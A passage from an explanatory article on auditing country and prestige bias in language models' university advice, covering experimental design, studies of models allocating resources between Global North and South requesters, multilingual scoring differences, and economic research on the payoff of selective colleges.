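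Other details mattered much more. Changing an English name to a Chinese, Indian or Pakistani one lowered the callback rate from 15.7 to 11.3 per cent, and replacing Canadian work experience with foreign experience lowered the rate from 11.0 to about 6 per cent. Recruiters told Oreopoulos that education matters little once an applicant has worked for four to six years, as all of these applicants had, so university names might matter more for new graduates.

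Chen (2020), in *The Value of US College Education in Global Labor Markets*, studied applicants at that earlier stage. In the main experiment, Chen sent about 26,000 applications to entry-level jobs in Beijing and Shanghai, listing degrees from 111 American and 62 Chinese universities. Chen divided each country's universities into three levels of selectivity and tested every combination of country and level.

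Employers called back 16.5 per cent of applicants with Chinese degrees, and the rate for those with American degrees was about 3 percentage points lower. Within each country, employers preferred applicants from the most selective universities to those from the least selective, by about 2 points for Chinese universities and 1 point for American ones. But the callback rate for applicants from very selective American universities was 1.1 points lower than for those from the least selective Chinese ones. A researcher who had compared only those two groups might have concluded that employers dislike selective universities.

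Chen's results also show that a country preference does not always favour the country with the higher-ranked universities. The gap was smallest for the best-paid jobs, which suggests that employers expected American-educated applicants to have better offers elsewhere. Firms that knew less about American universities may also have been more cautious.

### What an audit of advice would need

None of these experiments tests advice, and none of the audits of university advice described so far varies prestige and country separately. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* comes closest. It includes places such as Singapore and Switzerland partly because they have universities in the QS top 100, but it does not test both high- and low-ranked universities in each country.

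In a better audit, a student would name a subject and ask the model how suitable a particular university is. The model would score universities from 0 to 10, one at a time, and choose between pairs of them in separate requests. Scores are easy to average, but choices can reveal small preferences between universities that the model scores equally. The auditor should use the same set of students for every university, and none of them should come from the countries in the test. Otherwise the auditor could mistake advice to study at home for a preference for that country's universities.

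The choice of universities matters most. The auditor should pick a band of ranks in the student's subject that includes universities from both the richer and the poorer countries, such as 51st to 100th, and a second band much further down. Each of the four cells then needs several universities with a similar spread of ranks. Subject ranks suit the student's question better than overall ranks, since a university can be excellent at engineering and ordinary at law. The auditor would often have to leave out MIT and Harvard, because a poorer country may have no university of similar standing.

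Real university names carry associations besides prestige and country. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes a similar point about people's names: "A name rarely points to one clean attribute." The auditor should therefore repeat the test with invented universities, such as "Eastvale University, ranked 80th in the world for public health", and place Eastvale in the United States in half the requests and in Malaysia in the other half. A gap between the two versions would show that the model reacts to the country itself. If the gap were larger with real universities, the difference would probably come from other associations with their names. The test with real universities is still necessary because a model may detect that Eastvale doesn't exist, and because students ask about real places.

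When a model chooses between two universities, the auditor must ask about each pair in both orders, as *Need or Reputation?* did. Suppose a model picks the American university 70 per cent of the time when that university is listed first and 46 per cent when it is listed second. The average of 58 per cent is a fair estimate of the preference, but an auditor who used only one order would report either a strong preference for the American university or a slight preference against it.

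Several recent studies suggest that this precaution is still necessary:

- *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the order of the options affects the largest models it tested, including GPT-5.2, much less than smaller ones.
- *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the effect is strongest when the options are close in quality, as matched universities should be.
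- In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing the order changed the choice for almost 9 per cent of pairs in two sets of political science questions. The model leaned towards the second option in one set and hardly leaned either way in the other, so an auditor can't measure the lean once and subtract it everywhere.
- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that models drift further towards the early options as lists get longer, which is a reason to use pairs.

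Averaging the two orders can hide a model's preference. A model that always picks the first option will score exactly 50 per cent, regardless of any preference between the universities. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives a milder example, in which Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions. The model preferred its own descriptions 83 per cent of the time among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, but only 63 per cent of the time across all pairs, because the order decided most of the choices. The auditor should therefore also report how often the choice changed with the order.

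The wording of the request needs similar care. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words made up of "mango" and "peach". It was right 48 per cent of the time. When they put the list before the question, accuracy rose to 76 per cent, and when they kept the original wording but used "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead, it fell to 30 per cent. With 500 trials of each version, chance can't explain these differences. GPT-4 is now an old model, but an auditor still can't assume that a harmless-looking change has no effect. Using the same set of perhaps ten wordings with every university would keep one wording's quirks from deciding the result.

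Each version also needs several replies. Researchers who take one reply per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

### Treating the universities as a sample

The analysis should treat the universities as a sample from a larger group, just as a poll treats the people it interviews. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends mixed models for this, which are statistical models that estimate several sources of variation at once. For the advice audit, the model would be:

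score = average + (prestige effect × P) + (country effect × C) + (interaction × P × C) + university + wording + student + remaining variation

P is +½ for a high-ranked university and −½ for a low-ranked one, and C is +½ for a richer country and −½ for a poorer one. These values make the three effects match the formulas for the four-cell table. The "university" term allows scores to differ between universities in the same cell.

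A small invented example shows why that term matters. An auditor tests four universities in each cell and collects 100 replies about each, or 1,600 in total. The average scores are:

| Cell | Scores of the four universities | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High rank, richer country | 7.9, 7.6, 7.5, 7.4 | 7.6 |
| High rank, poorer country | 7.6, 7.5, 7.3, 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Low rank, richer country | 7.3, 7.2, 7.0, 6.9 | 7.1 |
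| Low rank, poorer country | 7.2, 7.1, 6.9, 6.8 | 7.0 |

The prestige effect is [(7.6 + 7.4) − (7.1 + 7.0)] ÷ 2 = 0.45. The country effect is [(7.6 + 7.1) − (7.4 + 7.0)] ÷ 2 = 0.15, and the interaction is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

Suppose individual replies typically differ from their average by 0.8 points. If the auditor treats all 1,600 replies as independent, the margin of error for each main effect is about 0.08, and the country effect of 0.15 looks well established. But universities in the same cell typically differ from their average by about 0.19 points. Treating the 16 universities as the sample gives a margin of about 0.21. The prestige effect is still clearly above zero, but the country effect could be anything from −0.06 to 0.36. The margin for the interaction is about 0.42, so this audit could not detect an interaction of the size found with MIT and UNAM.

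With only one university per cell, the country effect would depend heavily on which universities the auditor picked. It would be +0.60 with the highest scorers from the richer country and the lowest from the poorer one, and −0.25 with the opposite choice.

Collecting 1,000 replies about each university instead of 100 would reduce the margin of error only from 0.21 to 0.19, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between universities. To reduce the margin to 0.10, the auditor would need about 15 universities in each cell. Few poorer countries have 15 universities in the same high band for one subject, so the auditor would have to combine several countries, which differ in income and language.

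## Separating country from national income and from language

Even a crossed design with many universities doesn't show which feature of a country a model responds to. If a model scores American universities above equally ranked Malaysian ones, it may be reacting to the wealth of the United States. The language of the request may matter too, since a student who writes in English is more likely to live in an English-speaking country. Researchers have separated country from income by comparing many countries at different levels of wealth, and tested the effect of language by asking models about the same universities in several languages.

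### One resource and two requesters

The income study, *Need or Reputation?* by AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, uses the evaluation task in which a model plays a professor and decides who receives a paywalled article, a non-public dataset or the professor's own CV. The researchers tested three large models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two small ones that can run on a laptop (Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3n E2B).

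In a pilot, each model received an email from one person and decided whether to share the requested resource. All five models approved every request, regardless of the person's country. This doesn't rule out a preference, because a professor can send a paper to everyone who asks without deciding who comes first.

The researchers therefore made the resource scarce, so that the model could share it with only one of two people. Each prompt described one person from the Global North and one from the Global South. The two had the same academic status and had written equally politely, and neither worked at the professor's institution. They differed only in their country and in the order in which the prompt described them.

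The team paired each of 32 northern countries with each of 80 southern ones, making 2,560 pairs. They tested every pair with each combination of three resources, four academic statuses (from undergraduate to tenured professor), two orders and five models, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

### Correcting for the order

All five models chose the southern requester more often when that person came first. The table gives each model's median rate across the 12 combinations of resource and status, followed by an estimate that adjusts for order:

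| Model | South chosen when North comes first | South chosen when South comes first | Order-adjusted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 0.11 |

The large models favour the Global South and the small ones favour the Global North.

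The last column averages the results from the two orders as log-odds rather than percentages. The odds are the probability of choosing the southern requester divided by the probability of choosing the northern one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Over all its prompts, Llama chose the southern requester about 5 per cent of the time when the northern one came first and 55 per cent when the southern one came first. Those rates have log-odds of ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94 and ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20. Their average is −1.37, which converts back to a probability of about 0.20, close to the published 0.21. A plain average of the two percentages would give 0.30.

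Position alone can't explain Llama's choices. If Llama had picked the first person 95 per cent of the time regardless of who that was, it would have chosen the southern requester in 95 per cent of the prompts that listed them first, rather than 55 per cent.

Claude declined to choose in 3.3 per cent of its responses, typically answering "Neither" and explaining that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. It chose between nationalities in the rest, so it did not apply this objection consistently. It declined more often for dataset prompts (8.2 per cent) than for article prompts (0.1 per cent), and more often when the northern requester came first (5.7 per cent) than when the southern one did (1.0 per cent). The main analysis leaves out these refusals, but counting them as decisions against the southern requester only lowers Claude's average rate from 80.5 to 78.2 per cent.

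### Country or income

The large models favored requesters from some southern countries more than others. Requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won all or nearly all of their comparisons, while those from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates won far fewer. The latter three countries are rich, but the list the researchers used, which comes from the education network NORRAG, counts them as part of the Global South. It also includes Singapore and several members of the European Union, such as Bulgaria and Croatia. This mixture allows some comparison between southern and northern countries of similar wealth.

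The researchers measured income as gross domestic product (GDP) per person in 2023 and fitted a regression for each model:

ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = a + b × log₁₀(southern GDP ÷ northern GDP) + c × order

P is the probability of choosing the southern requester. When the two countries have equal incomes, the logarithm of their income ratio is 0, so the income term disappears. The order term averages to zero across the two orders, and a then measures the model's preference between regions at equal income.

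A second version of the regression gave each country's income its own term. For the three large models, a tenfold increase in the southern country's income divided the odds of choosing its requester by nine or ten. If a model favoured a requester from a poor southern country by 9 to 1, a requester from a southern country ten times as rich would have roughly even odds.

These are the estimates at equal income, next to the overall ones:

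| Model | Overall | At equal income (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.49) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.20) |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 0.11 | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.19) |

At equal income, Claude's preference for the Global South disappears, Gemini's becomes weak, and GPT-4o's reverses. GPT-4o favoured southern requesters overall because most of them came from poorer countries, but between two equally rich countries it favoured the northern one. An auditor would have missed this northern preference without the income analysis.

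The equal-income estimates depend on few direct comparisons. The southern country was richer in only 6.3 per cent of the comparisons, and many of those involved unusual places such as the Gulf states. When the southern country was richer, the three large models chose the southern requester 38 to 44 per cent of the time, which fits the regression fairly well. But GPT-4o still chose Singapore in most of the comparisons that included it, so income doesn't explain every choice.

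The evidence only partly supports the claim that income does not affect the small models' choices. Gemma clearly did not favour poorer southern countries as the large models did, but the estimated effect of income among northern countries is so imprecise that it could be as strong in Gemma as in the large models. A country's size or research capacity may also matter, because Monaco and Liechtenstein were among the seven least-chosen of the 32 northern countries in all five models, including the two that favoured the Global North.

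Researchers can't randomly assign incomes to countries, and poor countries also differ from rich ones in political stability, sanctions and access to journals. A more direct test would state the same research budget and library access for both requesters. If the large models favor Ethiopia over Switzerland because of need, that preference should then shrink.

Another approach is to use invented countries, which have no GDP. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Among eight invented countries, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 rated Zhaodong highest and Bretherland lowest, while the French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. A name that only sounds Chinese or English can therefore affect a model's choice, although the model may also infer a country's wealth from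 its name.

### What a forced choice can show

The pilot and the main experiment gave such different results that the forced choice may have created a preference rather than uncovered one. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in tests of gender, race and religion. For example, they asked models whether a school should hire Mary, and separately whether it should hire Mary or James. In most of their tests on gender, models treated men and women almost equally when asked about one at a time, but showed clear preferences when they had to compare them. When models were also offered a neutral option, their remaining choices were still skewed. The gap between the two formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

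*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side. It gave nine open models pairs of résumés, one with a section hinting at the applicant's ethnic background and one without it. When the models had to choose, they strongly favoured the résumé with that section, and the selection rates seemed to show severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94 per cent of the time. When the models scored résumés separately, the average gap between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

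Preferences between countries can depend on the answer options too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, on which a model could value lives in two countries equally, with a four-point scale without a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but such a ranking can mislead, according to the paper. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that between 48 and 100 per cent of answers about stated preferences were "equal" or "depends" when those options were available.

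A forced choice therefore shows which of two people a model favors when nothing else separates them, but not how strong that preference is or whether a detail, such as one requester having a better use for the data, would change it. *Need or Reputation?* included no such details and no option to decline.

Even so, university advice can also force a choice, since a model asked for three universities must leave out more than a thousand others. But real requests usually include more information about the student, so there should be fewer cases where universities seem equally suitable and a country preference decides between them.

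### Why the direction differs from university lists

Claude chose the American requester in 8 per cent of comparisons and Gemini in 5 per cent, among the lowest rates for any northern country. The United States is one of the two countries that models recommend most in university lists.

Part of the explanation may be that the professor task gives the country of the person who needs help, while an advice task gives the country of the university that would provide it. If a model associates a country with scarce resources, that would favour the country in the first task and count against it in the second. Such a model could send the Ethiopian researcher the article and still advise an Ethiopian student to study in Boston.

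The reasons the models gave fit this account. When they chose a northern requester, they often mentioned a strong academic tradition or a robust research ecosystem. When they chose a southern one, they mentioned limited infrastructure and barriers to paywalled research. These reasons are weak evidence, because the models wrote them after giving their decisions. The choices themselves offer some support, since the large models' preference for the South was strongest for paywalled articles, which poor universities are most likely to lack, and weakest for the professor's CV. But only the CV prompt explained why the person wanted the resource, so need was not the only difference between the prompts.

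Differences between the models could also explain the contrast. The lists in *Where Should I Study?* came from three small models, and no comparable audit covers lists from GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, leaned towards richer countries in both. The large models might recommend a wider range of universities, and if they do, there would be no reversal to explain.

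Post-training might have taught the large models to favour disadvantaged people when handing out a benefit. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models choosing who should receive something good tended to favour women, yet the same models gave stereotyped answers in other tests. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o's forced choices, which valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Such training would not necessarily affect university advice, since a list of universities doesn't look like a benefit to share out between countries.

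AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan suggest that weaker post-training might explain the small models' preference for the North, but they couldn't test this because their small models also differed in size and training text. Bladon and Bent compared seven models before and after post-training. Six had almost no preference for or against China beforehand, and their preferences between countries grew afterwards. Post-training can apparently introduce a country preference as well as remove one. But the test may have missed preferences in the earlier versions, and it covered international disputes, not universities or requests for papers.

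The task surrounding a question can also change which countries a model prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between 15 countries on traits such as having better "vibes" or being more democratic. The researchers asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured northern countries more when the question stood alone and southern countries more in the video script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its preferences most often and Llama 3.1 8B least. A result from a model playing a professor is therefore a poor basis for predicting what the same model would tell a student.

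People answering real requests seem to behave differently from the large models. *Need or Reputation?* cites an experiment in which an invented Pakistani doctoral student asked researchers for datasets. The student received more replies when writing from New York University than from the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The student's nationality stayed the same, so it can't explain the gap, but the universities' difference in country or prestige could.

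### The same universities in six languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of language with an advice task in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (also titled *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias*). A model played an experienced adviser helping a student choose between three universities, and it scored each one out of 10. In the example behind the title, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

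To build each triplet of universities, the researchers first chose two for comparison, one in an English-speaking country and one elsewhere or in a country with several official languages. They then put each university they wanted to study in the same remaining position, so that each was compared with the same two universities in the same order. They did this for hundreds of triplets and asked in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German. Most of the universities were in the QS top 100, which reduces the risk that a model had too little information about them.

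The main measure is the mean divergence score:

mean divergence = average score in the local language − average score across all languages

Suppose Chinese universities average 9.0 in Chinese and 8.4 in each of the other five languages. Their average across all six is 8.5, so the mean divergence is 0.5. This is smaller than the 0.6 gap between Chinese and the other languages because the overall average includes the Chinese score.

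A model might also give higher scores to every university when it answers in Chinese. Liu and colleagues adjusted for each language's average when they compared countries, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the mean divergence scores include this adjustment.

These are the scores for university applications, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| University's country | GPT-3.5 with | GPT-3.5 without | GPT-4 with | GPT-4 without | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet without |
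| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.24 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Canada | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Australia | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| China | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
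| Germany | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| South Korea | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With reasoning, GPT-4 gave Chinese universities an extra 0.52 points in Chinese but gave American universities only 0.01 extra in English. The local language raised scores in nearly every other non-English case. This matters for a student choosing between well-known universities, whose scores are often close.

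The American figure shows that GPT-4 scored American universities about the same in English as in the other languages. GPT-4 could still favor them, because a model that gave Harvard 10 points in all six languages would have a mean divergence of zero. If American universities already score close to 10 in every language, there is also little room for English to raise their scores.

### When the model reasons first

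In the main version of the test, the models analysed each university before scoring it. Across the five countries where English is not the main language, this analysis raised the average local advantage from 0.25 to 0.46 points in GPT-3.5, but only from 0.24 to 0.31 in GPT-4 and from 0.29 to 0.32 in Claude.

In GPT-4, reasoning reduced Japan's advantage from 0.46 to 0.17, increased South Korea's from 0.09 to 0.33, and hardly changed China's. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be closer to Western ideas of fairness and may reinforce cultural differences in other languages, but the scores are too uneven to establish this.

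The paper gives no margins of error, and other results suggest they could be large. When the prompt gave the student's gender, GPT-4's score for South Korea rose from 0.33 to 0.73 for women and 0.75 for men. The two rises are almost identical, so a gender bias can't explain them. Either mentioning any gender changed the answers, or the scores vary a lot between versions of the prompt. The tendency to favour local universities is more convincing than any single figure, because it appears in all three models.

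### What changing the language holds fixed

Translating the request doesn't change the university's country, rank or graduates' results. If a model scores Tsinghua higher when the request is in Chinese, neither the university's rank nor the quality of its courses can explain the difference. Translation is therefore a better control than comparing universities in two countries, which always differ in other ways.

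If a model scores Tsinghua higher in Chinese than in English, several explanations remain. The model may infer that someone writing in Chinese lives in China and would find Tsinghua cheaper and easier to attend. It may also infer that the student could follow lectures in Chinese, which is a good reason for a higher score. Chinese text may praise Tsinghua more than English text does, in which case the scores reflect a real difference in its reputation among Chinese and English readers. The model may also be more familiar with the university's name in Chinese characters than with its English spelling.

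Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to an implicit national bias, partly because the models listed similar priorities, including reputation, curriculum and cost, in every language. But a model can give cost the same importance in two languages and still answer as if the student lived in a different country in each case.

An auditor could remove much of this uncertainty by describing the same student in every language, for example a Kenyan in Nairobi who speaks English and Chinese and has a budget of $15,000 a year. The language of the request would then give the model little extra information about the student. If Tsinghua still scored higher when the request was in Chinese, the student's home country and ability to follow the lectures would be poor explanations.

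### Newer multilingual tests

Liu and colleagues used models from 2024. Several of the newer tests described here examine the effect of language with more recent models or better controls, but none of the newer tests scores universities.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* comes close to the test with the Kenyan student. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) asked three open models everyday cultural questions in eight languages and measured agreement between the languages on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without a stated nationality, the models scored between 0.31 and 0.58. An instruction such as "You are a person from Mexico" raised the average scores only to between 0.32 and 0.62, so the language of the prompt still affected the answers when the nationality was explicit. However, the instruction gives the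 nationality to the model rather than to the person asking, so a student's own statement might have more effect.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to values surveys with those of Chinese and American participants. Each of three changes brought the answers closer to those of the Chinese participants: writing in Chinese, telling the model it was from China, and using a Chinese-developed model. An audit that changes two of these together cannot separate their effects.

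Language is also an imprecise guide to where a student lives. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" The right answer depends on the country, but the questions did not name one. In languages other than English, the models included the American answer about 50 per cent of the time, while overlap between countries' answers alone would produce only 26 per cent. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia. If university advice follows the same pattern, a Honduran student who switches from English to Spanish might get more recommendations for universities in Spain but no more for universities in Honduras.

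The effect of language differs between models. In Bladon and Bent's disputes, Mistral leaned against France in English and towards it in French, but it tended not to pick either country in English, so the size of the change is uncertain. Five of the seven models became more favourable to China in Chinese and two became less so, a split that could easily happen by chance.

Web search could add another effect of language. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) gave models, including GPT-5.2, contradictory information in different languages. The models tended to rely on the version in the language of the question. If a Chinese page and an English page give conflicting information about Tsinghua, the model might therefore follow the one in the student's language.

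Some newer models are much more consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes and Claude on 93.8 per cent. Llama did so on 58.3 per cent and Mistral on 50.0 per cent. The local advantage in university scores may have shrunk in the same way, but a yes-or-no vote would rarely reveal a difference as small as half a point out of 10.

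## When reputation is evidence of quality and when it is not

A model that prefers famous universities may be giving good advice. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge its quality only after buying it. A master's degree is similar, since a student can't try it out before paying, and MacLeod, Riehl and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Big Sort* that reputation works in education much as it does for such goods. A good reputation summarises what many earlier students and employers learned, so an adviser who knows nothing else about a programme would be wrong to ignore it. If employers respond to the name, the name itself also helps graduates, even when the teaching is no better than elsewhere.

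A university's reputation may come from the students it admits. If Harvard admits people who would have succeeded anywhere, its graduates will do well however little Harvard adds. Its name would still be good evidence of a job applicant's ability, but a student asking for advice has the same abilities wherever she enrols, so she needs to know how much difference the university would make to her.

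Economists have tried to measure that difference, mostly for undergraduates studying in their own country. They usually measure a university's standing by how selective it is, which only partly matches its global rank.

### Students with the same offers

*Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) studied people who had entered 30 American colleges in 1976 and were working full-time in 1995. It measured a college's selectivity by its students' average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Among people with similar test scores, school records and family backgrounds, those who had attended a college with a 100-point higher average earned about 7.6 per cent more.

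That comparison leaves out much of what admissions officers see, such as essays, interviews and letters of recommendation. If the officers are good judges, students at selective colleges will be more promising than others with the same test scores. Dale and Krueger therefore used the officers' decisions as data. Suppose the University of Pennsylvania and the less selective Penn State accept the same two students, and one enrolls at each. Both students impressed the admissions officers at both colleges, so a later difference in their pay is more likely to come from the college.

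Few students apply to exactly the same colleges. Dale and Krueger treated colleges as equivalent if their average SAT scores fell in the same 25-point band, and then compared students with the same combination of acceptances and rejections. They tried stricter and looser matches too, as well as a simpler method that compared students who had applied to equally selective colleges, whether or not they got in:

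| Students compared | Number | Change in earnings per 100 SAT points | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar scores and backgrounds | 14,238 | +7.6% | ±3.1 |
| Same decisions from colleges in the same 25-point bands | 6,335 | −1.6% | ±4.3 |
| Same decisions from colleges with the same average score | 2,330 | −10.6% | ±7.1 |
| Same decisions from colleges in the same guidebook category | 9,202 | +0.4% | ±3.1 |
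| Applied to equally selective colleges | 14,238 | −0.1% | ±3.5 |

The gain disappears once the comparison accounts for where students applied or which colleges accepted them. In the last row, the colleges a student applied to predicted earnings better than the one they attended. Students earned about 9 per cent more when the average score of the colleges they applied to was 100 points higher.

One weakness of the method, which Dale and Krueger discuss, is that students who turned down the most selective college may have been unusual. Of the students with more than one offer, 62 per cent chose the most selective college. Some of those who chose Penn State instead may have had a scholarship it gives to especially promising applicants, which would make Penn State look better than it is. This may partly explain the large negative figure, which comes from the smallest group. Dale and Krueger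 still found a substantial payoff to attending colleges with higher tuition fees after financial aid, so the results do not show that all colleges are equally good for earnings.

Students from low-income families, however, did earn more after attending selective colleges. In *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, Dale and Krueger (2011) used government earnings records, followed the 1976 entrants until 2007 and added people who had entered college in 1989. The average return was again generally indistinguishable from zero, but it remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had less education. In *Where Should I Study?*, all three models recommended less prestigious universities to students who called themselves low-class. If the American pattern holds more widely, these are the students most likely to benefit from attending a prestigious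 one.

### Reaching the top 1 per cent

A university can greatly change a few graduates' lives and still have little effect on the average outcome. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked admissions records to tax data to study the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). At several of these colleges, the study compared applicants admitted from the waiting list with applicants rejected from it.

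A college might admit someone from its waitlist because its orchestra needs a particular instrument, which has little to do with later success, or because that applicant is especially promising. Chetty and colleagues checked whether colleges were picking the most promising applicants by looking at how the same people fared in admissions at other colleges. If they had been, other Ivy-Plus colleges should have been more likely to accept the applicants admitted from the waitlist than those rejected from it, and they were not.

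The published version of the study, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), compares Ivy-Plus colleges with the average flagship public college, meaning a state's leading public university. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a flagship raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 50 per cent (60 per cent in the 2023 version), nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. In the 2023 version, however, admission from the waiting list had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on students' average earnings rank.

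These findings are compatible. A 50 per cent increase could be a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, which would change the result for about 5 students in every 100. Moving from the 97th to the 99th percentile also barely affects the average percentile rank, however much more money it brings. When Chetty and colleagues repeated Dale and Krueger's method with their own data, they found the same pattern of more people at the very top and little change on average. Dale and Krueger's 1995 survey could hardly have shown this pattern, because its highest option was "more than $200,000" and they had to give everyone who chose it the same value.

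Chetty and colleagues disagree with Dale and Krueger about who gains. They found no significant difference in gains between students from richer and poorer families, but they asked a narrower question, comparing several Ivy-Plus colleges with leading public universities.

How much weight an adviser should give a famous name depends on the student's plans. Someone who hopes to join an elite firm has a good reason to prefer Harvard to a public university. But a future engineer, in Dale and Krueger's example, would probably earn at least as much after Penn State as after Williams College, which is far more selective but offers no engineering degree.

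### What a name predicts and what attendance causes

India is an unusually clear example of a college's name predicting a larger advantage than attending the college causes. Graduates of India's prestigious public colleges get better marks in their final exams and earn more than graduates of private colleges. But the International Growth Centre's *Public versus private college education in developing countries* points out that the public colleges admit only the very best students, so these differences are not in themselves evidence of better teaching.

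Sekhri (2020), in *Prestige Matters*, compared students who just reached the school exam score required for admission to the elite public colleges with students who just missed it. The two groups have nearly the same record, but only the first can attend. According to the American Economic Association's *The elite-school wage premium* (2020), reaching the cutoff raised later salaries by about 8,000 rupees, when entry-level jobs in the sample paid between 15,000 and 40,000. Reaching the cutoff did not raise marks in the final college exams.

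The name of a public college therefore predicts both higher marks and higher pay, but for students near the cutoff, attending one seems to cause only the higher pay. Employers may treat the degree as a rough sign of talent, or the colleges may offer useful contacts. Either way, a student who mainly wants a good salary has reason to care about the name, while one who mainly wants to learn more does not, at least if the final exams measure the kind of learning she wants.

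Jia and Li (2016), in *Access to Elite Education, Wage Premium, and Social Mobility*, used a similar method in China, where admission depends on a national entrance exam. In their surveys of around 40,000 graduates, those from elite universities earned considerably more, even among people in the same occupation and industry. Mani and colleagues (2015) reviewed earlier research and report that most studies find that elite colleges raise wages, while the evidence on exam performance is mixed.

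These studies support giving prestige some weight in advice, especially about earnings. Each study compares universities within one country, so they don't support sending students abroad for prestige. In Chen's hiring experiment in Beijing and Shanghai, employers called back fewer applicants with American degrees than with Chinese ones, so the same advantage may not carry across borders.

### Country facts that belong in the advice

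A good adviser cannot ignore the university's country either. At least five facts about it may matter more to a student than a modest difference in rank:

| Country fact | A student for whom it may be decisive | A student for whom it may not matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees and living costs | One who depends on family savings | One with a full scholarship that any university will accept |
| Visa rules | One who needs a visa and may not get it | A citizen of the country |
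| Right to work after the degree | One who needs a local salary to repay a loan | One with a job waiting at home |
| Language of teaching | One who speaks only English | One who is fluent in both languages |
| Recognition of the degree | A future nurse who needs a licence | A programmer whose employers ask for no licence |

The same fact can favour different countries for different people. Suppose two Ghanaian students ask about studying in Germany. One plans to return to Ghana as a nurse, so she needs to know whether the Ghanaian regulator will accept a German qualification. The other wants to work for a German car company, so a German degree may help him even if few people in Ghana have heard of the university. An adviser who gave both students the same answer because Germany is "good for education" would ignore what each of them needs.

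This suggests that a justified preference for a country should follow from what the student has said and change with the student's plans, money or languages. A general preference stays much the same for everyone, as Llama's preference for Edinburgh did across six nationalities. Nationality alone is a good reason to change visa advice, but a poor reason to assume that a student has little money.

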